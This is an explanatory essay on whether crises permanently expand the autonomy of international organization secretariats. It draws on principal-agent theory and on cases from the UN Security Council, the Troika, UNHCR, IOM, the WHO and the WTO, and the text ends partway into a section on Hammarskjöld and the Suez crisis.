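# Do crises permanently expand the autonomy of international organization secretariats?

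## What secretariat autonomy is, and how to tell whether a crisis changed it

An international organization is a standing body that three or more states create to handle shared business, such as disease control, shipping rules or loans to governments in trouble. The member states vote, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work under an executive head, whose title may be Director-General, Managing Director or Secretary-General. In ordinary times the head needs the members' consent for most important decisions. In a pandemic, a debt crisis or a war, the head often acts more freely, either because the members allow it or because the head goes ahead without asking. Political scientists disagree about whether this freedom lasts. Some hold that it tends to, some that governments take it back once the danger has passed, and some that the outcome depends on identifiable conditions.

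### How an international organization works, and why states use staff at all

Most of the larger international organizations have a similar structure. Every member state has a seat in an assembly, which meets about once a year and adopts the budget and the main rules. A smaller executive board meets more often and supervises the work. The secretariat sits below both. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, these bodies are the World Health Assembly, the Executive Board, and a staff under the Director-General.

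*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks 2014) collects the usual reasons why states use a secretariat instead of settling everything among themselves. A secretariat can gather information that governments would not share with one another, and it can draft and order proposals so that members don't keep returning to the same options. It also makes governments' promises more credible, because someone other than the government that made the promise monitors whether it is kept. Treaty drafters cannot foresee every contingency, so someone also has to fill the gaps they leave. A crisis is the extreme case of this last problem, which is why crises and staff discretion so often go together.

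States delegate much more to some secretariats than to others. Hooghe and Marks studied 72 organizations as they stood in 2010 and counted in how many of nine domains, such as drafting the budget, proposing policy and vetting new members, the secretariat could take the initiative. The count was typically one or two in organizations with a single policy and four or five in those covering twenty. The staff of the Universal Postal Union, a single-policy organization, draft the budget and little else. Organizations with more members also tended to have more powerful staffs. But scope, size and the other factors in their model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in what states delegate, so each organization's own history, including its crises, could also matter a good deal.

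### Principals, agents and slack

Much of this research borrows the terms "principal" and "agent" from economics. A principal hands over a task and an agent carries it out. When the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have its staff negotiate the terms of a loan, the members together are the principal and the staff are the agent. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues add that a principal must be able both to grant authority and to revoke it. For example, the United States Congress is the president's principal when it lets the president write environmental regulations and keeps the right to withdraw that permission. Its power to remove a president by impeachment does not make it a principal on its own.

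On this definition, member states always have the authority to take back what they gave the secretariat, but they may not be able to assemble the votes because the principal is a group of governments that want different things.

Agency slack occurs when an agent acts independently in a way its principal does not want. It can be shirking, where staff put in too little effort, or slippage, where they push policy towards their own preferences. When an agent has many principals, they may disagree about whether an action is slack. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) describes how the United States regarded this as slippage by the UNESCO secretariat and withheld its contribution. Russia and the African and Arab states had supported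 the admission and did not think the staff had done anything wrong.

### Delegation, pooling, and why authority is not autonomy

States can give up control through delegation or pooling. In delegation, they give decisions to a body that is not made up of states, usually the secretariat. For example, the secretariat of the Andean Community, a group of South American countries, drafts legislation, prepares the annual budget and can take a member state to court, though each government keeps a veto over final decisions. In pooling, states give decisions to a body of states in which a majority can outvote any one of them. Members of the International Maritime Organization, for example, adopt shipping regulations by simple majority, and its staff of about 300 mostly serve the committees. Across the 72 organizations they studied, Hooghe and Marks found practically no correlation between delegation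 and pooling (r = 0.02). The IMF and the World Bank pool the most, but that alone doesn't show how free their staffs are.

An organization can gain authority without its secretariat gaining autonomy. Authority is an organization's recognized right to make decisions that bind or direct others, whoever inside it makes them. Autonomy is how far the secretariat can decide and act without the prior consent of member states. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) stresses this difference in *International authority and the emergency problematique* and illustrates it with cases. Within three weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. This large gain in authority went to a council of fifteen states, led by the United States, in which the Secretary-General has no vote. In the SARS outbreak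 of 2003, by contrast, WHO staff issued travel warnings on their own initiative.

Autonomy is harder to judge when staff exercise power at the urging of governments. During the euro crisis, officials of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF drew up the conditions on which Greece and other debtors received loans, but on Kreuder-Sonnen's reading the creditor governments, above all Germany, had prompted them to use this power. In such cases, it helps to ask who could have stopped the decision beforehand. If a few governments could have done so easily and informally, the staff had less autonomy than the documents suggest.

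Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from discretion, which an agent has when its mandate sets the goal but leaves the means open. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. On this account, autonomy is the room for independent action an agent still has after the principal has chosen the staff, monitored them and threatened them with sanctions.

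### Discretion that states grant and discretion that heads seize

Emergency discretion is freedom to act beyond the normal rules or practice that a crisis is used to justify. Members can grant it by vote, authorizing the head to spend, lend or order something, usually in a text that sets limits and sometimes an expiry date. The head can also act without authorization, and the members may then approve the act (ex post ratification), rebuke the head, or say nothing. Hawkins and colleagues treat discretion as something the principal always puts into the contract on purpose, which is too narrow for emergencies because it leaves out this second case.

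An institution can seize power without defying its members. Kreuder-Sonnen points to the European Central Bank, which began buying the debt of euro governments in 2010 even though, in his view, the treaties barred it from becoming their lender of last resort. Most of those governments supported the purchases behind the scenes. An act can therefore break the rules without being agency slack, and members' silence is hard to interpret because it may reflect consent or relief that somebody else took the decision.

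The distinction also affects what evidence remains. A grant leaves a document, so researchers can later check whether its powers expired on the date it set. After a seizure, the rulebook is unchanged, and the only evidence is the precedent set when the head did something previously thought impossible.

### A test with two dates and three measures

To find out whether a crisis changed a secretariat's autonomy, one can compare its autonomy on the day before the crisis with its autonomy about five years after it. The five-year interval is a convention that gives an assembly time to amend its rules and pass a few budgets, but is short enough that the crisis is still a plausible cause of any change. The starting date matters more than the interval. A comparison that starts at the height of the emergency will show autonomy falling almost everywhere, because secretariats nearly always lose some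 of their extra freedom once the danger passes.

The easiest thing to compare is a secretariat's written powers, meaning what the treaty, the regulations and the rules of procedure let it do. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) gives delegation and pooling scores for 76 organizations for each year from 1950 to 2010, so many organizations can be compared before and after a crisis. But it deliberately leaves out any practice that has only an informal basis. Its nine domains also concern the ordinary business of an organization, so a new power to declare an emergency might hardly change the total score.

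We therefore need to look at whether the head used the power again when a similar crisis came, and whether he or she asked the members first. A secretariat may do more than the text provides for, as when its head acts on an unwritten precedent, or it may do less. Hooghe and Marks cite an observer of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation who found that its secretariat barely performed even the modest role its charter gave it. This measure is inconclusive if no second crisis comes within five years, because an unused power may have lapsed or may simply not have been needed.

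Money and staff also matter. Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, argue that an organization's power depends on its capabilities as well as its formal tasks. For example, the right to send teams anywhere in the world gives a secretariat's head very little without a budget for flights. Heldt and colleagues treat budget and staff cuts as signs that states are reacting to slack, along with the hiring of an outside evaluator and the creation of a monitoring committee. But they concede that cuts can have other causes, such as a corruption scandal or a change in what governments want. A falling budget is therefore weaker evidence than a new monitoring committee, which is harder to attribute to other causes.

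All three measures can also overstate a crisis's effect. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that international organizations have gained authority, unevenly but steadily, since 1945. If a secretariat's powers were already growing before the crisis, part of the change between the two dates would have happened anyway.

The comparison can end in four ways.

| Result | What one finds about five years later |
|---|---|
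| Lapse | The rules are as they were before the crisis, and the head no longer uses the emergency power |
| Codification | The permanent rules now contain the power, with no significant new limits |
| Codification with new checks | The permanent rules contain the power, together with conditions such as an expert panel, a time limit or a duty to report |
| Rollback | Member states have withdrawn the power or added restrictions, and the head may have less freedom than before the crisis |

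The literature calls it a ratchet when emergency discretion outlasts the crisis. The clearest case is codification, when the emergency power is written into the rules. If the rules also add new checks, whether autonomy grew depends on how tight those checks are; a power that needs the board's approval each time is hardly a gain. A ratchet can also happen without a rule change. If the secretariat's head keeps using an unwritten power and the members have stopped objecting, the discretion has lasted as settled practice, and it would be a mistake to record a lapse because the text is the same.

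### An invented case

Suppose forty states run a Grain Reserve Organization, which stores wheat in case of famine. Its rules let the executive head release grain only after a board vote. A blight destroys two harvests, and the head releases a third of the stock without waiting for the vote.

Five years later, the assembly has amended the rules. The head may now release up to a tenth of the stock without the board's approval if a panel of agronomists agrees, but must report to the board within thirty days. Two smaller shortages have since met these conditions, and both times the head still went to the board first. The members have also cut the emergency unit from sixty posts to twenty-five.

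Written powers have grown, but practice has returned to what it was before the blight, and staff numbers have fallen. Someone who read only the rules would report an expansion of autonomy, and someone who read only the payroll would report a rollback. The right label is codification with new checks, but it should appear alongside the findings on practice and staffing, because the head has a power that he or she does not use and fewer people to use it with. Averaging the three findings into a single score would hide the differences between them.

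### During the crisis and after it

Whether a head gained freedom during a crisis and whether the head kept it are separate questions that need different evidence. The first concerns the few weeks or months when governments are frightened, short of information and glad of anyone who seems to know what to do. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, on the adoption of Resolution 1373: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" When the Council proposed a similar measure in 2004, a sizeable group of states, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, objected. The fear had faded, and they had had time to work out what they stood to lose from the precedent. What governments tolerate in an emergency is thus a poor guide to what they will later write into the rules or remove from them.

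Much of the research doesn't reach the second question. Heldt and colleagues examine sixteen United Nations institutions to find the conditions under which slack occurs, but not how long it lasts. Hooghe and Marks explain why some secretariats had more powers than others in a single year, 2010. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, criticizes principal-agent accounts as static by definition because they treat an organization's tasks and resources as fixed once the states have signed the contract, although the World Bank and the IMF have clearly changed since theirs were signed. Kreuder-Sonnen does address the second question, and argues that emergency powers tend to become permanent. But he chose his three cases to show that this can happen in very different organizations, so they cannot show how often it does.

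## The view that emergency powers tend to become permanent

The idea that emergency powers outlive emergencies comes from research on national governments. The economic historian Robert Higgs set it out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), about the growth of the United States federal government. In the summary on Econlib, an economics website, Higgs traces most of that growth in the twentieth century to the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis the government raised taxes, started spending programmes and regulated more of the economy. Afterwards it gave up much of the added power but never all of it, which Higgs called a ratchet effect.

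A ratchet in this sense can occur even if the government reverses most of the growth. If an agency has 100 inspectors before a war, 500 during it and 200 five years later, the government has reversed three-quarters of the increase, but the agency is still twice its old size. Higgs also did not think a crisis was enough on its own to produce a ratchet. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, stresses the role of ideology in his account, in which prevailing ideas about what government is for either limit or encourage its growth in an emergency, and the emergency can in turn change those ideas.

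The legal scholars Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, whom Kreuder-Sonnen quotes, write that officials "grow accustomed to the convenience of emergency powers" and are unlikely to give them up. Kreuder-Sonnen doesn't think habit alone determines whether the powers last. An emergency leaves some people with more power and others with less. The winners try to keep their gains, the losers try to reverse them, and the result depends on the means each side has. The ratchet argument therefore amounts to a claim that the winners are usually stronger. That argument is contested even for national governments, and Kreuder-Sonnen cites Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule as scholars who reject it.

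### Sudden leaps and slow creep

Political scientists already had an explanation for mission creep, in which secretariats outgrow their mandates. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore attributed it to bureaucratic culture. Staff follow their own routines and tend to define problems in ways that call for more work by their own organization, so tasks accumulate. Principal-agent scholars also describe gradual expansion, but they argue that staff exploit gaps in their instructions, in steps too small for the members to recognize as slack (independent action the members don't want).

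Kreuder-Sonnen argues that crises produce what he calls an authority leap, an abrupt and public expansion of an organization's power that it justifies as necessary. Horizontally, the organization takes on functions that belonged to other bodies, as when an executive starts making laws. Vertically, it overrides rights of the states or people who have to obey it. The European Central Bank's rescue of the euro had to be public, because its president Mario Draghi's 2012 promise to do "whatever it takes" could calm investors only if they heard it.

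Mission creep can survive because nobody notices it, but everyone sees an authority leap, including the governments that lose by it, so its survival needs a different explanation.

### Why a leap is hard to reverse

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a leap requires the consent, or at least the silence, of an international organization's most powerful members. The organization has no police force to make states obey, so it depends on their recognition, and its strongest members can withhold money or question its authority in public. The core of his case is that these members usually either direct the new power or escape its burdens, so they have little reason to abolish it afterwards and plenty of influence with which to protect it. Powers that strong states dislike rarely come into existence, so the powers that do exist after a crisis tend to have the support of strong states.

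Voting rules help the states that want to keep an emergency power. Many organizations can change a formal agreement only by unanimity or a large majority. In an assembly of 150 states with a two-thirds rule, 51 states can keep a power that 99 want to abolish. But a high threshold protects whatever is already in the written rules. If an executive head has assumed a power without authorization, 51 opposing states can stop the others from adding it to the rules. And if the original grant had an expiry date, its supporters must find the votes to extend it.

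An unwritten power relies on precedent. International law changes partly through practice. When states collectively welcome an act that seems to break a rule, that act can become the accepted reading of the rule. Few international courts have compulsory jurisdiction, so a ruling seldom interrupts this process, and each use of the power makes the next one easier to defend.

Where a court does have jurisdiction, its judges may defer to the executive for fear of striking down a measure that turns out to have been essential. A ruling in the executive's favour then gives the power a legal footing it lacked before, which leaves opponents worse off than if they had never sued.

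Kreuder-Sonnen also borrows an argument from national politics that, because executives hold the information, their opponents often can't see the intelligence that would prove the danger has passed. He offers less support for this mechanism at the international level, and none of his explanations for how powers lasted in his three cases relies on it.

### The Security Council becomes a legislator

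The Security Council's response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 is his clearest example. Until then the Council had mainly responded to particular threats in particular places. Resolution 1373 imposed general duties on every state, with no end date. Governments had to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze suspects' assets, tighten border controls and share intelligence. Some of these duties came from a 1999 convention that only a minority of UN members had ratified, so the Council bound governments to rules they had been free to decline. The United States drafted most of the text, with some help from Britain, and had to change almost nothing at home.

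The Council used the same method again in 2004. Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The states that objected, nearly all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, argued that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate and that one body should not both make rules and enforce them. They won a few changes of wording but could not secure a repeal, because each of the five permanent members could veto it and all five had counter-terrorism plans that the new power served. In 2014 the Council passed Resolution 2178, on foreigners travelling to fight for Islamic State, and Kreuder-Sonnen found hardly any critics outside the universities. Resolution 2396 added further rules on border security and criminal justice in 2017. Within sixteen years, the Council had thus repeated three times an act that many lawyers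 thought beyond its powers, without seeking formal authority for it.

The veto explains why the objectors couldn't undo the resolutions, but not why most of them stopped objecting. Monika Heupel offers an explanation in her contribution to *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), which examines the committee that oversees Resolution 1540. The committee associated itself with respected non-proliferation bodies and matched states that needed help with organizations that could provide it. It also copied procedures that governments knew from human rights treaties, such as regular written reports. Heupel adds cooptation, in which a power holder offers potential opponents privileges in return for support. Together, she argues, these practices made an extraordinary power look routine. They may also have made it more useful, since she accepts that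 the matching service was mainly meant to get states the help they needed. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a government stopped objecting because it had grown used to the resolution or because it had begun to benefit from it.

### The Troika and the courts

The euro crisis shows how a court can help make an emergency arrangement last. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF (the Troika) set and monitored the loan conditions for the debtor states. Governments on the verge of default could hardly refuse. The conditions extended to labour law and health care, and under the third Greek loan package of 2015 the Troika could review and potentially veto economic legislation.

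The first rescues had a doubtful basis in the European treaties. In 2011 the member states amended the treaties to allow a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, and to require strict conditions for its loans. An Irish member of parliament, Thomas Pringle, challenged the fund, and the Irish Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2012, with the crisis still going on, the court upheld both the fund and the amendment, citing the financial stability of the euro area as a whole, and so gave the rescue system a firmer legal basis than it had before the challenge.

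The fund and its loan conditions are a good example of codification. Kreuder-Sonnen also lists the veto over Greek laws among the powers that persisted, but this is weaker evidence, because a power attached to a loan depends on the borrower still needing the money. It is also doubtful how much of the lasting gain went to officials. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in the same collection by Heupel and colleagues, suggests that the Commission mostly carried out policies that governments had negotiated, though he credits the European Central Bank with more initiative.

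### Hungary, 1956: a temporary agency goes global

Two organizations that help displaced people offer better evidence about staff. In late October 1956 large numbers of Hungarians began to cross into Austria, and about 200,000 eventually fled after Soviet forces crushed an uprising. The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) was badly placed to lead the response. According to Kecskés's *Origins of a Global Humanitarian Organization*, it had started with only 34 employees. According to UNHCR's own history, the agency was also temporary, with a mandate due to expire in 1958, and had no executive head, since the High Commissioner had died in July and his successor, Auguste Lindt, took office only after his election in December. Austria's interior minister, Oskar Helmer, still wanted the agency to coordinate the relief effort. UNHCR's senior staff took on the work,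 and the General Assembly confirmed the role afterwards.

The expansion outlasted the crisis. In 1957 the General Assembly authorized the High Commissioner to use his "good offices" as a go-between and fundraiser for refugees outside Europe, whom the agency had largely left aside until then. Lindt soon set up a programme for people displaced by the Algerian war of independence. UNHCR's *Sixth Report on the activities of the Office* records that the UN's Economic and Social Council also recommended extending the agency for five years. A United Nations document on the agency's work describes the Hungarian operation as an application of a general policy of solving any new refugee problem completely and at once, so that no group remained stranded in the first country of refuge.

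UNHCR says that states accepted its worldwide role largely because of Lindt's diplomacy. An agency's praise for its own former head deserves some caution, but Kecskés, working from archives, also concludes that the Hungarian crisis helped turn the office into a global institution. Member states still kept a good deal of control. They voted for the good offices formula, and they could again let the agency close when its five-year extension ended.

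### The Gulf War, 1990–91: an exception becomes a template

The International Organization for Migration (IOM) went further on its staff's initiative. For decades it had mostly arranged transport for migrants and refugees at governments' request, and some observers saw it as little more than a travel agency. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, huge numbers of foreign workers needed to leave. Most had not fled their own countries, so they were not legally refugees and did not fall squarely within UNHCR's mandate. UNHCR still offered to lead the response, but the United States, which headed the military coalition and had the most influence in IOM, preferred IOM. IOM's first team reached Kuwait City on the American ambassador's plane. IOM evacuated about 155,000 people by the end of 1990 and later helped more than 600,000 displaced Kurds return home.

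Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow's *Crisis and Change at IOM* traces how the Gulf operation, which IOM at first regarded as a one-off, became a template. The Director-General, James Purcell, expected similar crises and had the operation's leader set up an Emergency Response Unit, which started work in 1992. The unit trained and equipped existing staff, so it needed no new money at first, and the member states had no part in creating it. Within three years it had worked in Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Chechnya. The secretariat didn't propose a plan that formally listed emergency help among its tasks until 1995. Some governments worried about duplicating other agencies, but none seriously opposed the work itself. IOM didn't have to amend its constitution, because the phrase "organized transfer" of migrants was vague enough to cover almost anything.

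The same sequence followed later crises. During the civil war in Libya in 2011, IOM expanded its office in neighbouring Tunisia from two or three people to about a thousand within a week, and its members then approved a permanent emergency fund and a written framework for migration crises. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, it ran treatment centres, although its mandate did not cover health emergencies. The Netherlands and others raised concerns about this, but American praise quietened them, and IOM produced a framework for health work at borders. Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow attribute this pattern to increasing returns. Each operation gave the staff experience and a reputation for speed, which made it easier for governments to call on IOM again than to build an alternative.

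Much of their inside account comes from four interviews with current or former IOM officials, one of whom ran the Gulf operation and then the new unit. A larger problem for the ratchet argument is that IOM gained tasks more clearly than it gained autonomy. Donors pay for most of its work project by project, so although IOM can do many more things than before the Gulf War, it may still need a donor's agreement for each of them. In Libya it ran short of money for charter flights at the height of the evacuation, partly because the United States preferred to fund work in Iraq. In the Ebola epidemic IOM hesitated to respond because it feared for its staff's safety, but the United States insisted.

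### Changes that start in the field

People far below the executive head sometimes change policy. Kortendiek (2025), in *From the bottom up?*, followed officials and aid workers on the Greek island of Chios during the European refugee crisis of 2015–16. A deal between the EU and Turkey had introduced a new interview, in which staff of the European Asylum Support Office, an EU agency, helped decide whether an asylum seeker's claim should be considered in Europe or in Turkey. "Vulnerable" people were exempt, but nobody had fully defined the term.

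Headquarters gave little guidance, so the interviewers worked out what to ask by trial and error. They began with a few simple questions, such as how a person had arrived and why they could not return to Turkey. Lawyers from small charities started to prepare applicants for the interview, and asylum seekers asked doctors in the camps to certify their medical conditions. After many arguments between the professions, the list of questions and indicators grew much longer, which greatly slowed returns to Turkey. Field staff turned their solutions into checklists and procedures, which the agency's headquarters then put into training materials that it used across the EU. A former head of training told Kortendiek that such material often serves as the guideline because no other exists.

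Kortendiek spent 530 hours on Chios as a volunteer and observer, interviewed 27 training and operations specialists and analysed 119 training documents. In January 2025 two officials of the agency's successor told her that 2016 had been a turning point and that the agency now had good routines as a result. So some of the improvisation had lasted almost nine years. But she picked an extreme case to build a theory, and she expects staff to keep revising such solutions. She also found that some lessons from the field never reached the handbooks because the organizations involved could not agree on them.

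Her case has features of both categories in Kreuder-Sonnen's distinction. The interviewers changed the policy within weeks or months, as in an authority leap, but in small steps that few people outside the island would have noticed, as in mission creep. Member states have to find a change like this in a training manual before they can reverse it.

### How much of this applies to secretariats

Only one of Kreuder-Sonnen's three cases, the WHO's response to SARS in 2003, involved a secretariat acting on its own. The mechanisms also work best for powers that states hold themselves. A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to protect Resolution 1373, whereas an executive head has no vote and depends on the continued support of powerful members. By Kreuder-Sonnen's own account, the WHO's travel warnings harmed no powerful states except those whose territory they covered.

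UNHCR and IOM add two cases in which staff took more of the initiative, but both organizations are famous for having grown. Historians would be much less likely to study an organization that improvised in a crisis and then went back to its old work. Kreuder-Sonnen calls the ratchet a "probabilistic tendency, not an institutional automatism", and he notes that many cross-border crises produced no leap in authority, while in others organizations managed with their ordinary powers. With three hand-picked cases, he doesn't try to measure how strong the tendency is.

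He also does not say when a coalition of states will be strong enough to force a rollback. For a secretariat, the coalition may not need to be large. The United States left IOM short of aircraft in Libya by spending its money elsewhere, without needing to win a vote.

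## The view that member states take the discretion back

Other scholars expect member states to take emergency discretion back once the danger has passed, partly because governments control the money. The best case for this view comes from principal-agent theory. Hawkins and colleagues find that states control international organizations with much the same instruments that national politicians use on domestic agencies, and that effective controls are not inherently harder to design at the international level. They reject the view that these organizations are bureaucracies beyond their creators' control.

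### Why governments would want it back, and how they could get it

On this account, a principal weighs the benefits of delegating a task against the expected losses, which include the agent's unwanted actions and the effort of supervising it. A crisis temporarily shifts that balance. When a disease is spreading, waiting a week for a board meeting may do more harm than an occasional bad decision by the staff, so governments accept loose control. After the epidemic, delay does little harm, but the staff are as likely as before to do things governments dislike. Governments then have a reason to tighten control even if the executive head behaved perfectly.

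Member states also have the means to take discretion back. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, list four instruments from earlier work on delegation. A principal can write a narrow contract, screen the people it appoints, require reports, and set up several agents to check one another. If these fail, it can cut funding. Heldt and colleagues give an example from the WHO. In 1993 the Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates United Nations bodies from outside, reported that the WHO was falling short in its work on local health systems. Member states froze the WHO's regular budget, and major donors cut their contributions.

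A crisis also makes unwanted action easier to notice. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which the principal routinely inspects the agent's work, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for someone to complain. Patrols take a lot of work and can miss small changes. But a government whose country's hotels empty after a health warning will complain within days. The large, public increases in authority that Kreuder-Sonnen describes are therefore the kind of action most likely to prompt complaints.

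Cortell and Peterson cite Mark Pollack's argument that staff who expect governments to punish them will adjust their behaviour beforehand, so the most effective controls produce the fewest open sanctions. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a decade without sanctions could mean either that control was nearly perfect or that governments exercised none.

### When control fails

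Member states often disagree about what they want, and the governments that like what a secretariat did can protect it from the others. Staff also tend to know more than the people supervising them. Heldt and colleagues add that charities, companies and other outside groups can give a secretariat information to use against its own members, though they concede that these groups may also inform the members about what the secretariat is doing. A vague mandate makes it hard for member states to prove that an official has exceeded it.

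Disagreement among member states doesn't explain much by itself, because almost every organization has some. Cortell and Peterson argue that its effect depends both on whether the staff need approval before they act and on how many governments must agree to overrule them.

| | Many members must agree to overrule the staff | A few members can overrule the staff | No members can overrule the staff |
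|---|---|---|---|
| Staff need prior approval | Staff cannot shift policy | Staff can try to persuade members | Does not occur |
| Staff can act without approval | Staff can change policy alone | Staff can try to persuade members | Staff can change policy alone |

Dispersed votes thus hinder whichever side needs the members' support. Staff who need approval before acting must win over a large and divided membership, and will usually fail. If staff can act first, their opponents must win over that membership instead. The prediction that members will take discretion back is therefore weakest where staff can act alone and members need a consensus to stop them.

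This matters only if the staff want something different from what the governments want. Cortell and Peterson expect career professionals, such as doctors or trade lawyers, to develop shared views about what their organization should do. They think officials on loan from a government are much less likely to do so.

### Doctors and judges who overstepped

The WHO shows how much the outcome can vary within one organization. Its staff are mostly health professionals, but they need a two-thirds vote of the Assembly to approve their budget. In the 1960s developing countries came to hold two-thirds of the seats, enough to outvote the main donors, and the budget grew quickly on the Director-General's recommendation despite the donors' objections. After the donors threatened to leave, he agreed with them in 1967 on a ceiling for annual budget growth to keep their support.

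WHO staff could act alone on disease outbreaks because publishing information required no vote. In 1970, when the government of Guinea refused to report a cholera outbreak, Director-General Marcolino Candau announced it himself, admitting that he was acting outside the health regulations. Member states showed little reaction. Even so, according to Cortell and Peterson, the staff never again exceeded the regulations in this way, and from 1995 they lobbied to have the regulations revised. The precedent had lapsed through disuse, so when staff took the new step of warning travellers away from affected places during the SARS outbreak of 2003, they had to establish their freedom to do so largely from scratch.

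In the second organization, the World Trade Organization (WTO), members protested openly. The WTO's Appellate Body, made up of seven judges, heard appeals in trade disputes. In 1998 the judges decided that they and the lower panels could accept written arguments from campaign groups and other outsiders, although governments had considered and rejected this when they negotiated the treaty. Most members objected, but the decision stood because overturning it required a consensus that included the few governments, such as the United States, that agreed with the judges.

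In November 2000 the judges went further and published a procedure for outsiders who wanted to make submissions in a dispute about asbestos. The members called a special meeting, whose chair told the judges to use "extreme caution" in future. Although the members still lacked the consensus to overrule them, the judges rejected all seventeen submissions that followed. Cortell and Peterson attribute the retreat mainly to the judges' fear for their standing with member governments. So strong enough protest can restrain people when formal controls don't, at least if they care what the protesters think.

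The WTO also shows how a voting rule that protects an agent for years can later be used against it. Governments appointed the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so any single member could block a new one without needing a majority against any ruling. Heldt and colleagues describe how several American administrations did so, arguing that the judges had exceeded their authority. From December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal.

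Cortell and Peterson (2006), in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?*, conclude that even agents that could depart from their members' wishes usually do what their members intend, and that SARS and the WTO rulings were exceptions. Neither WTO dispute arose in an emergency, so the disputes show how control works in general but provide little evidence of how often crisis powers end.

### Slack in sixteen United Nations institutions

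Heldt and colleagues looked for the features that make slack likely, using 23 management reports by the Joint Inspection Unit on sixteen institutions. They counted the UN's tourism organization twice, before and after a reorganization, making seventeen cases. For each case they scored four features from 0 to 1: how far authority was spread among departments, whether the secretariat or the states controlled hiring and promotion, how much access outside groups had, and how vague the mandate was. They based the score for slack on how many of their four signs of a reaction by member states appeared in the reports. These signs ranged from outside evaluators to staff cuts.

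They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of features that reliably go together with an outcome. It suits a study with too many cases for detailed histories and too few for ordinary statistics. Two combinations together covered nine of the eleven cases of slack. In both, the secretariat controlled its own staffing. In the first, outsiders also had wide access, as at the WHO and the International Labour Organization. In the second, authority was also spread among departments and the mandate was vague, as at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

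Staffing matters most in both. By their scores, the secretariat had more control over personnel than states did in eleven cases. Ten of those showed slack, compared with one of the six cases in which states had more control. Formal powers seem to matter less. The Universal Postal Union, whose staff have few formal powers, was the only institution to show all four signs of slack. Its Director-General had promoted people without oversight from the members.

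Two organizations were exceptions to the staffing pattern. The Food and Agriculture Organization controlled its own hiring but showed little slack, perhaps because so many of its staff were temporary. It issued 6,477 short-term contracts in a single year, nearly twice the number of its regular staff, and people who leave within months have little chance to develop a common cause against the members. At the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, donors controlled many posts through earmarked money, yet there were strong signs of slack. The office was formed by a merger in 1997 and still had two governing commissions with separate budgets, so each part could blame the other.

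Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects slack only after states have responded to it, which weakens the study as evidence on whether members take discretion back. An executive head who exceeded the rules and got away with it would score zero, as would one who never exceeded them. We therefore can't learn from the study what share of slack governments punish, which is what we need to know. States can also respond without taking discretion back. The reports on the WHO recorded an outside evaluator and a monitoring committee but no budget or staff cuts, and a head can usually tolerate an evaluator.

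### Why should a temporary shock have a lasting effect?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, the law professors whom Kreuder-Sonnen names as critics of the ratchet, make the theoretical objection in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about national governments and civil liberties. In their view, people who predict a ratchet seldom identify a mechanism that lets powers expand in an emergency but stops them from contracting afterwards. Before the crisis, the rules reflected a balance between those who wanted a stronger executive and those who did not. If the same people remain after the danger passes, with the same interests and resources, they can bargain again and should arrive at roughly the old rules.

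This is a good objection to any account that relies on officials getting used to their powers. But the voting thresholds that protect written rules can keep an emergency power in place even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a board has twelve members and needs eight votes to change a rule. Five would like the executive head to have an emergency power and seven would not, so the head doesn't have it. In a crisis all twelve vote for it. Afterwards everyone returns to their original view, and the seven try to repeal the power, but they are one vote short. The same governments with the same preferences can thus be stuck with either rule, depending on whether there has been a crisis. Bargaining again helps only if the seven can offer one of the five something it wants more than the power.

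The other reply, which appeals to precedent, is weaker. A precedent can make a power look lawful, but it can also make opponents more wary, as the Security Council found in 2004.

Those who side with Posner and Vermeule can reply to the voting argument that governments will insist on an expiry date if they foresee being unable to take the discretion back. The five would then need enough votes to renew it, instead of just enough to block its repeal. It is doubtful that governments would foresee the problem in the middle of a crisis, but they have plenty of time to learn between crises.

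The voting argument also doesn't apply to budgets. A written rule stays in force until somebody changes it, but a budget runs out unless the members renew it. If adopting the budget requires a two-thirds majority, a third of the members can block spending that the rest want. Formal powers are therefore likely to survive a crisis better than the funds for using them, which is roughly what happened to the second Secretary-General of the United Nations.

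### Dag Hammarskjöld from Suez to the Congo

Dag Hammarskjöld became UN Secretary-General in 1953. On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt, and Britain and France joined the attack to regain control of the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the matter went to the General Assembly. On 4 November it gave Hammarskjöld 48 hours to produce a plan for an international force to supervise a ceasefire. Nobody had set up such a force before. He worked out its principles, chose among the contingents that countries offered, and negotiated with President Nasser the terms on which they could enter Egypt. The first soldiers landed on 15 November. The Assembly had appointed the commander and created an advisory committee of seven states, but it left most of the decisions to Hammarskjöld.

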